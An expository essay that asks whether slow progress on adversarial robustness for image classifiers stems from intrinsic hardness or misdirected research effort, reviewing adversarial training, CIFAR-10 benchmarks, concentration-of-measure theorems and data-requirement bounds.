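# Is slow progress on adversarial robustness due to intrinsic hardness or misdirected effort?

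## What slow progress means and what the two explanations predict

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take in the brightness values of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Today these programs are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a change too faint for a person to notice could make such a network return almost any label, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

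Adversarial robustness is the ability to resist such changes. Researchers have worked on it ever since, but nobody has a classifier that is reliably robust, even for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes. One explanation is intrinsic hardness, meaning that the problem itself requires too much data, computation or structure. The other is misdirected effort, meaning that incentives and habits led researchers to weak tests, poor targets and shallow papers, and that a better-run field would have made more progress.

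### One altered photograph

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual illustration. GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then computed the gradient, which shows how a slight increase in each of the picture's brightness values would change the network's error. The routine used to train networks can compute this quickly. They moved each value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store, in whichever direction increased the error. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures.

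Small changes to the input can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average size *m*. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs. Each image in CIFAR-10, the standard test bed for robustness, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. With ε at 8/255 of the brightness range and all weights of size *m*, this attack shifts the sum by about 96*m*. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the sum by less than 2*m*.

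Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep real networks nearly linear because that makes them easy to train. Their experiments on handwritten digits fit the arithmetic. An ordinary network got 89.4% of adversarial examples wrong. Training it on digits with random noise lowered that only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

### What counts as robust

A classifier is robust only relative to a threat model, the stated limits on what an attacker may change and know. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask of any such model what the attacker wants, how much the attacker knows, and which inputs the attacker can actually produce. In the usual CIFAR-10 threat model, any wrong label counts as a success, and the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. But the attacker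 must start from a test image chosen by someone else and may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

That maximum is the perturbation budget. It is a bound on the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values by the maximum at once.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Nobody can check every image within the budget, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. *Obfuscated Gradients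 Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, whereas a defender has to show that none exists.

### Adversarial training

One of the few defences to survive repeated attack is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples that the trainer generates against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had used one-step attacks for this. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, as a minimum over a maximum:

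$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* for an image with correct label *y*, 𝒟 for the population of images, δ for the change to the image, ε for the budget, and *L* for the loss, a number that is large when the network is badly wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over images. If the whole expression is close to zero, no attack within the budget can do much harm on average, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

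Neither problem has an exact solution for a real network, so in practice the trainer alternates between two approximations. For CIFAR-10 the procedure runs like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, pull it back to the limit.
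4. Repeat the move and the pull-back, seven times in all.
5. Keep the original labels, compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
6. Go on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, since the network has changed.

Steps 2 to 4 are called projected gradient descent (PGD), though they are strictly gradient ascent because they increase the loss. The pull-back is the projection. Step 5 is ordinary training on unusual pictures.

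Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is the right one for improving the weights, but its conditions do not quite hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the method by experiment. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found many different local maxima with nearly the same loss, which suggested that PGD was not missing some far worse image nearby. The method fails if the inner attack is weak. At this budget, networks trained on one-step examples learned to classify that narrow set but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD returned the same class for every picture.

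Their large network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, down from 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% robust accuracy. They called this "far from satisfactory" but thought robust networks might be "within current reach".

### How slow is slow?

In early 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with their own gradient methods and measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In July 2026 *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, put the best CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%. The best classifier not designed for robustness has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

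The two robust figures come from different attacks. The later one uses AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a third gradient-based method, and one that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. For networks of this kind, AutoAttack is harsher than a good PGD attack by only about one percentage point, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. So the change of attack doesn't explain the 28-point gain and, if anything, makes it look slightly smaller than it is.

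The share of images that an attacker can attack successfully has roughly halved in eight years, which would be decent progress in some fields. Whether it is slow depends on the comparison. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defences, compares the result with the effort: more than nine thousand papers in ten years, on a task that he says any five-year-old can do. The slides of his earlier talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), make the comparison with symmetric-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. By his account, that field took fewer than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect". The comparison is a little unfair, because the designer of a cipher also designs the problem, whereas researchers working on image recognition can't choose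 what objects look like. Still, a quarter of small images remain vulnerable to changes that people mostly don't notice, and that needs explaining.

### Four reasons why no robust classifier has turned up

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, sorted the possible reasons into four:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
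3. A modest amount of data would do, but finding the classifier takes an impractical amount of computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

If no robust classifier exists, or if learning one takes more data or computation than is available, the problem is intrinsically hard, and changing how researchers work would not remove the obstacle. If a suitable algorithm exists but remains undiscovered, the cause could be misdirected effort, or the algorithm could simply be hard to find. Some methods take decades to think of even when researchers work sensibly, and no theorem about data or computation covers that kind of difficulty. Ruling out the three formal kinds of hardness would therefore not be enough to show that the field has misdirected its effort.

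Bubeck and colleagues describe the four possibilities as mutually exclusive, which is right if the question is whether robust learning is possible at all. But the benchmark measures robust accuracy as a percentage, and different obstacles can limit it at different levels. Missing ideas might hold the score at 50%, a shortage of data at 75%, and the lack of any better classifier at 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues, extrapolating from hundreds of training runs, do expect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to level off near 90%. If different obstacles apply at different levels, no single one explains the whole gap, and it is more useful to ask how much of it each one accounts for.

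### Three claims inside "misdirected effort"

People who blame the field's habits tend to run together three charges that call for different evidence.

One is that evaluation was too weak. Croce and Hein argue that unreliable tests slow a field down because nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones, and many defences of those years did later fail against better attacks. Researchers can overestimate a defence in good faith. A network assigns each class a raw score and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves every label the same, but the network's confidence now rounds to exactly 100%, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD, an attack that follows this gradient, then fails, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack began to work. This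 is called gradient masking, where a defence makes adversarial examples harder to compute without removing them.

Another criticism is that researchers chose the wrong target. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that defence papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can get past an automatic filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers will not mind, so a defence against invisible changes protects very little. Carlini makes nearly the opposite objection in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can alter every pixel may have been too hard an opponent to start with. If Carlini is right, that target is intrinsically hard. Gilmer's objection explains why the research protects few real systems, but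 it cannot explain a score of 75% on the benchmark researchers concentrated on, where progress should, if anything, have been fastest.

A bad target could hold the score down only if the benchmark itself is flawed. One possible flaw is that images are scored against their original labels even after they are altered. If a change within the budget really turned a blurred deer into a horse, a classifier that answered "horse" would count as fooled. Bartoldson and colleagues found images roughly like this among those their best network misclassified.

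The remaining criticism is that hiring committees and conferences favoured many quick papers over a few deep ones. This is the hardest to test. A strong common attack fixes evaluation in a year or two, and a community can agree on a new threat model, but nobody can rerun the decade with different incentives.

### What each explanation predicts

| If this happens | Intrinsic hardness predicts | Misdirected effort predicts |
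|---|---|---|
| The field adopts a strong common test | Inflated scores fall, and real progress stays slow | Good ideas stand out, and progress speeds up |
| Training data and computing power grow | Scores climb at a rising price, or stop at a ceiling | New ideas bring large gains that scale alone does not |
| Experts re-test the most careful defences | These hold up but gain little, or fail as well | Careful work holds up and gains a lot; careless work fails |
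| Researchers adopt more realistic threat models | Defences stay weak unless the attacker loses a lot of power | Useful defences appear fairly soon |
| The problem moves to another domain | The same weakness returns | Results differ with the habits of the field |

Some of these tests separate the two explanations better than others. The adoption of a common benchmark mainly tests the claim that weak evaluation has slowed progress. If progress stays slow afterwards, weak evaluation becomes a much less plausible explanation for the current slowness, but career incentives could still explain it, because a better attack doesn't change what gets a researcher hired.

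How robustness changes with more data and computing power is more informative, because it also distinguishes between kinds of hardness. Steady gains from more data would suggest that data were the bottleneck. No gains would point to a ceiling, or to training methods that cannot use the additional resources. A ceiling is harder to argue for because people mostly classify the altered pictures correctly, which they should not be able to do if no robust classifier existed.

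A change of domain may be a poor test of the two explanations, though it looks like the cleanest one, because the same researchers often move with the problem and bring their habits along. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models that Carlini co-wrote, warns that security research on these models studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old image benchmarks. Renewed failure under those conditions would fit either explanation. A case in which the builders badly wanted robustness, knew how to test for it and had the money to pursue it would be much stronger evidence.

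### How hardness breeds shallow work

The two explanations can both be true. Rando and colleagues describe progress on small perturbations as slow and often hindered by evaluations that lack rigour. Carlini answers his own question about the lack of progress with "Defenses are really hard", then adds on the next slide, "That can't be all though."

The two causes can also reinforce each other. If only two of a hundred proposed defences help, and a lax test passes 30% of the useless ones, about 31 defences are published, two of which help. If the problem were easier and thirty of the hundred helped, the same test would pass 51, of which 30 help. With the same reviewers and rewards in both cases, hardness alone turns a mostly sound literature into a mostly worthless one, and an outsider reading the worthless one would naturally blame the reviewers.

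The compute needed for adversarial training has the same effect. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the ten-step attack now commonly used makes each training step take nine times as much compute, and that their best model took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. A small group without these resources has a strong incentive to publish a defense that needs little compute, such as a filter that cleans the image first. Lax tests tend to pass this kind of defense even when it doesn't work.

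Misdirected effort can also be mistaken for hardness. Nine thousand papers have not produced a solution, but if most of them varied a handful of ideas and tested the results badly, far fewer were serious attempts, and the paper count is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Years of sound testing and continued effort by well-funded groups without a solution would be much better evidence.

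## High-dimensional geometry and whether any robust classifier can exist

The most discouraging of the four reasons Bubeck and colleagues listed is that no robust classifier exists. In 2018 several groups proved theorems that seemed to support this. The theorems all rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every point lies close to any set that isn't negligibly small. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, almost every correctly labelled input has a mistake nearby, which an attacker can reach with a small change to the input.

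### Mistakes on a sphere

On a globe of radius 1, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface has its edge 0.98 above the plane of the equator. So the cap is a small disc, and most of the globe is far from it.

In 500 dimensions, each point on the sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the points therefore extends down to a height of about 0.10, and a typical point is about a tenth of the radius away from it.

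A cap also keeps mistakes farther from the rest of the sphere, on average, than any other set covering the same share of it. This follows from a classical isoperimetric inequality.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to a task they invented. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to name the sphere. If the model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most roughly

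$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a normal distribution has only a share μ left. For an error rate of 1% that number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the distance is at most 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. The bound is also very hard to improve by making fewer mistakes: doubling the distance would take an error rate of about one in 600,000.

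Trained networks came close to this limit. One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack that kept each altered point on its original sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. The formula allows about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Sixty other networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data, also came close to the limit for their error rates, so design made little difference to how far away the mistakes were at a given error rate.

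The bound does not constrain a model that makes no mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose form suited the task. When trained on 50 million points, it learned the rule exactly and had no adversarial examples. It did have them when trained on only one million, although its error rate was far too low to measure by sampling. So a robust classifier exists even for the spheres, but the theorem shows that it must be almost perfectly accurate.

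CIFAR-10 looks different in this respect. Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' network less accurate but far more robust, the reverse of what one would expect from the spheres.

### What the general theorems assume about images

Researchers don't think photographs lie on a sphere, so the argument matters only if it extends to data that more closely resembles them. Three groups extended it, each making a different assumption about the data.

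*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes only that the space of inputs is concentrated, meaning that if a region holds 1% of the inputs, expanding it by a short distance makes it cover half of them, and expanding it by a second short distance makes it cover almost all. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, a small change to almost any input can therefore make it err. Spheres, normal distributions, and inputs made of many independent parts are all concentrated. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper leaves open whether images are concentrated.

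*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator produces the images from *d* random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. Smooth here means that the image never changes more than *L* times as much as the numbers do. Under this assumption, unless one class makes up more than half the images, a change of size 2*L* is enough to alter the label of over 80% of images, whatever the classifier. A typical image has a size of about √*d*, so with *d* at 1,000 and *L* at 1, the attacker needs a change about 6% as large as the image. This result covers perfect classifiers too, because it concerns the distance to the border between labels, and every classifier with more than one label has a border.

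Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assumed that no class is too tightly packed. They treated a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per brightness value, each running from 0 to 1. Let *U* be the density of a class at its most crowded spot, where 1 is the density of pure static, spread evenly over the cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of images that are misclassified or can be fooled is at least

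$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the straight-line length of the change. (This is the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who corrected a misprint in the original.) With *U* at 1 and ε at 1, the share is over 99%, and a change of length 1 is tiny in a cube whose diagonal, for CIFAR-10, is 55.

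The formula gives a much weaker bound for the usual threat model, which limits the change to each value separately. With ε = 8/255, the bound is negative even when *U* is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets in the cube do grow that slowly under such changes, so the weak bound isn't a defect of their proof.

*U* is also far from 1 for real pictures, because neighbouring pixels tend to match, while most of the cube is static that no camera would record. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly packed the images are in three sets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from image generators. They computed the volume of a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies. For seed photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fits in a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the volume of the cube.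 *U* must then be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷, which makes the guarantee vacuous. They had to pad each class with flipped, rotated and filtered copies to get a stable volume, so the exact exponent means little, but no plausible correction would make the assumption hold.

### Does resolution make it worse?

The same study found that attacks got easier as images got larger. For an adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool the network on 90% of images fell more than fivefold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. So vulnerability rose with dimension even on data that don't satisfy the theorem's assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

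An older result gives some reason to think the networks themselves are part of the problem. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images, by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not alter the fundamental limit on robustness, because the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in exact proportion to the size of the picture. Yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. The extra vulnerability must have come from training, because enlarging the digits did not make the best possible classifier any less robust.

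They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of values per image. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that its images are more varied and so less tightly packed, which would make the fundamental limit worse. That is plausible, but comparing trained networks can't establish it; the limit has to be measured directly.

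### Measuring the limit on CIFAR-10

Gilmer and colleagues had made a first attempt at this on MNIST. They looked for a set containing 1% of the digits that was as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. The mistakes of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3. They were therefore much closer than the error rate required, and no theorem like the one for spheres could hold for these digits.

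Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the idea into a general method. Call the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong its error region, *E*. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on every input within ε of that region, and these inputs together make up the expanded region *E*<sub>ε</sub>. The lowest robust error open to any classifier with a clean error of at least α is therefore

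$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon) = \inf_{E}\,\{\,\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\,\}$$

where μ is the share of images a region contains. Nobody can search all possible regions, so the researchers searched one family of shapes:

1. Rank the training images by how close their neighbours are, and keep the most crowded part.
2. Sort those images into groups of similar pictures and draw a box around each group.
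3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, adjusting how many images to keep until about 5% of all images fall outside.
4. Expand the region by the budget, which shrinks every box by 8/255 on each side, and count the images now outside on data not used to draw the boxes.

The crowded parts go inside the boxes because an error region that touched a dense cluster would swallow the whole cluster when it expanded.

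With 40 boxes, the best region grew from 5.94% to 18.13% of the images. The researchers then repeated the search at an error rate close to that of Mądry and colleagues' network, the best at the time, which had 12.70% clean error and 52.96% robust error. The best region in this search grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. Concentration could not account for the 24-point gap between 29.21% and the network's robust error.

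This does not provide a better classifier. Turning the region into one would require a program that gives the right label everywhere outside the region and a wrong label everywhere inside it, and the only known way to write that program is to start with the right label for every possible image. The search does not use the labels, so the estimate would stay the same if someone relabelled every picture in CIFAR-10 at random, although nobody could then learn to classify the pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that finding a classifier whose errors fall only in the region might be much harder, or infeasible.

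Today's best model has about 6.4% clean error and 24.7% robust error, which is within seven points of the 18.13% region. Later networks have achieved much of the improvement that the 2019 estimate suggested was possible. The true minimum may be below 18.13%, because that figure is the robust error of a single region, and the search that found it covered only one family of shapes. The narrower gap therefore doesn't show that the field is nearing a geometric limit.

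### Better searches, and a limit that uses the labels

The true minimum turned out to be much lower. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, so an image belongs to it if a weighted sum of its brightness values passes some threshold. The distance from any image to the cut has an exact formula, and the search only involves choosing good weights. The researchers took these from the directions in which the images vary most.

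Their best region for CIFAR-10 grew from 5.22% to only 6.28% at the usual budget, which moved the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. Even at twice the budget, the region reached only 7.34%. They tested both methods on artificial data where the exact answer is 84.13%. The half-space search gave 84.18%, while the box search found no region that stayed below 100%.

A classifier might, for example, err only on the very darkest pictures. An attacker who can darken each pixel by 3% of the brightness range could then cause new errors only on pictures that were already nearly dark enough, so the error region hardly grows.

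On MNIST, the box method had estimated the lowest possible robust error at 8.28%. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust error of 10.70%, so it looked close to the best possible. The half-space search then found a region that grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, which showed that the network had been close to the limit of the box method. Any later model that seems to approach an estimate of this kind could also be close only to the limit of the search method.

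Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, objected that no real classifier errs like this. Classifiers tend to fail on images that are hard to label, and very dark or very bright images are not always hard to label. Using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people labelled each image, they gave every image an uncertainty score equal to 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% of people choose "deer", the official label, and 40% choose "horse", the score is 0.8. The average score was below 0.1 for all images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust models got wrong.

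Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For a classifier with at least 8% clean error, this condition on labels lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best model they compared had 66% robust accuracy.

This limit is more realistic but less fundamental. The condition describes how current classifiers fail, and a future classifier might fail differently. Today's best model, with less than 8% clean error, already falls outside the stated range. The search, like the earlier ones, covers only some shapes, so the true limit may be higher. The most ambiguous images also directly account for little of the robust error. When Zhang and Evans let a 2019 model abstain on the most uncertain 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

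### Separated classes and human eyes

A more direct way to argue that a robust classifier exists is to check whether the classes are far enough apart to allow one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.21 apart, where distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. An attacker can change each value by at most 0.031, which is less than a sixth of that distance.

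They also proved that a gap like this is enough for some classifier to have no errors and no adversarial examples within the budget. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2*r* from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from the cats and more than *r* from the rest, so its label stays the same.

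The proof needs every possible cat picture, but a real classifier is trained on only a few thousand. A new cat picture is usually some distance from all of those, so the argument no longer applies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap on samples and that other pictures could fall between the classes. The distance measure also makes a large gap easy to reach, since two pictures count as 0.21 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. The result is good evidence that a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 exists, but it does little to show that anyone could learn one from 50,000 images.

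Human vision supports the same conclusion. Fawzi and colleagues noted that their theorem applies to any classifier, including a person. If a smooth generator with many independent inputs produced natural images, small changes would fool people too. But people correctly name most of the pictures that fool networks, which suggests that natural images don't have that structure.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because an attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person. People have therefore never faced the attack that the benchmark uses, and they do misjudge some attacked images, as Bartoldson and colleagues found. Still, "no robust classifier exists" could be the main explanation only if an attacker with the right tools could fool people nearly as easily as networks, and there is no evidence for that. However, human vision doesn't prove that the task is learnable from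 the data and computing power that researchers use, because a person has years of visual experience and an evolved brain.

### How much of the failure is geometry

The size of the effect can be read off the gap between clean and robust error, since that gap is what an attacker adds.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean error | Robust error | Added by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box search, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 18.1% | 12 points |
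| Half-space search, Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1 point |
| Search using labels, Zhang and Evans | 8% | about 18% | about 10 points |
| Best model today | 6.4% | 24.7% | 18 points |

Each search gives an upper limit on how much of the 18-point gap geometry could make unavoidable under that search's conditions. For concentration alone, the relevant limit is the lowest, about one point. If classifiers must keep failing mainly on ambiguous pictures, the limit could be as high as ten points, but ambiguity would account for most of that, and nearly half of the gap would still be unexplained.

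This rules out the strongest version of the intrinsic hardness explanation, at least for small images and small budgets. It only slightly supports the view that researchers misdirected their effort, because a robust classifier can exist and still take more data or computation to find than anyone has.

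## How much more training data robustness needs than accuracy

Even if a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 exists, 50,000 training images may be too few to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a large network until it resisted PGD on nearly all of its training images. On new images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. Its robustness had overfitted to the training images, and the usual remedy for overfitting is more data.

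### A task that one example can teach

To find out how much more data robustness needs than accuracy, Schmidt and colleagues invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The centre of the first class is an unknown list θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the centre of the second is −θ, the same list with every sign reversed. They generate each example by choosing a class with equal probability and adding normally distributed noise to every number in its centre. The noise has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>.

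Suppose an input has 3,072 numbers, like a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4.5. Any single number is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, because the noise is more than twice the difference between the two centres. But a learner can take one labelled example, reverse its signs if it came from the second class, and use the resulting numbers as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products, and picks the first class if the sum is positive. For inputs from the first class, the sum averages about 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,150, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

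If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.25, the best attack is again to move each number against the sign of its weight. The weights here are mostly noise and have an average size of about 3.7, so the attack takes about 2,800 off a sum that averages 3,072. Robust accuracy falls to around 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The noise in the weights did little harm on ordinary inputs because it mostly cancelled out, but the attacker can make all of it count in the same direction.

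Averaging several examples reduces the noise. With four examples, the average weight is about 2.0, the attack removes only about 1,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for budgets up to a quarter, this averaging rule needs at most a constant times ε²√*d* examples. Below a budget of about *d*<sup>−1/4</sup>/4, one example is still enough. If each input in this task had a million numbers, √*d* would be 1,000 instead of 55, but one example would still be enough for clean accuracy.

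### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

A cleverer rule might need fewer examples than averaging, but not many fewer. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half if the number of examples *n* satisfies

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where *c* is a constant. A program that gives every input the same label does equally well. The proof runs roughly like this:

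1. Draw the centre θ at random and give the learner *n* examples.
2. Work out the best estimate of θ from those examples, and call it *z*. As far as anyone can tell from the examples, new inputs from the first class are normally distributed around *z*, and new inputs from the second class are distributed around −*z* with the same spread.
3. Let the attacker subtract *z* from every input in the first class and add *z* to every input in the second.
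4. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no rule can tell them apart.

The attacker can do this only if no entry of *z* is larger than the budget. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate stays close to zero and the attack is within the budget. More examples move the estimate towards the true centre, until the attack exceeds the budget.

These steps don't depend on how the learner works, so neither unlimited computing power nor a different kind of network would help. The attacker doesn't need to see the classifier, because one change per class works against any classifier trained on those examples. Szegedy and colleagues had also seen attacks carry over between real networks.

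A learner could still do better with prior information about θ, such as which entries were likely to be large. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that building more prior knowledge into networks might make them more robust, although researchers usually prefer to let a network learn from data alone.

### Why black-and-white digits were easier

In a second task, every pixel is either 1 or −1. The two classes have templates with opposite values at every pixel, and each pixel of an example matches its class's template slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy. Linear classifiers again need about √*d* examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor.

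But a simple defence is to round every positive value to 1 and every other value to −1 before classifying. An attacker who can move each pixel by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding restores the original image exactly, and one training example is enough for robustness too.

MNIST digits are close to this case, since most of their pixels are almost black or white. Schmidt and colleagues built fixed thresholds into the first layer of an MNIST network. Even with ordinary training, the network nearly matched the best robust accuracy of the time at a budget of 0.1, and it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no real difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not just black or white.

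Researchers had tested several defences mainly on MNIST, where adversarial training already worked well. Results on MNIST poorly predicted results on photographs, so the choice of test data probably made the general problem look closer to solved than it was.

### Training on fewer images

The same researchers then measured how much data robustness needs on real images. They trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size, they kept the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. In all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than the same clean accuracy did. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show the curves flattening, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy.

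These curves are weaker evidence than the theorem in one respect. They show how much data adversarial training needs, and a better method might need less.

### From 50,000 images to 2.8 million

Applied directly to CIFAR-10, the square root seems to underestimate how much data robustness needs. Each image has 3,072 input values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. If 50,000 images are enough for accuracy and robustness takes 55 times as many, robustness would take about 2.8 million. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images, more than a hundred times that number, and reached 74% robust accuracy.

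This is a rough comparison and not a consequence of the theorem. The factor of 55 leaves out ε² and the constants. In the worked example above, which has the same 3,072 numbers, four examples were enough. The lower bound is weaker still at this size. For a learner with one example and σ at 4.5, the lower bound on robust error is close to zero unless the budget is above about 0.7, nearly three times the budget in the example. A real image also contains far fewer than 3,072 independent numbers. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 partly repeats what it learned there, so 300 million of its images are probably much less useful than 300 million new photographs.

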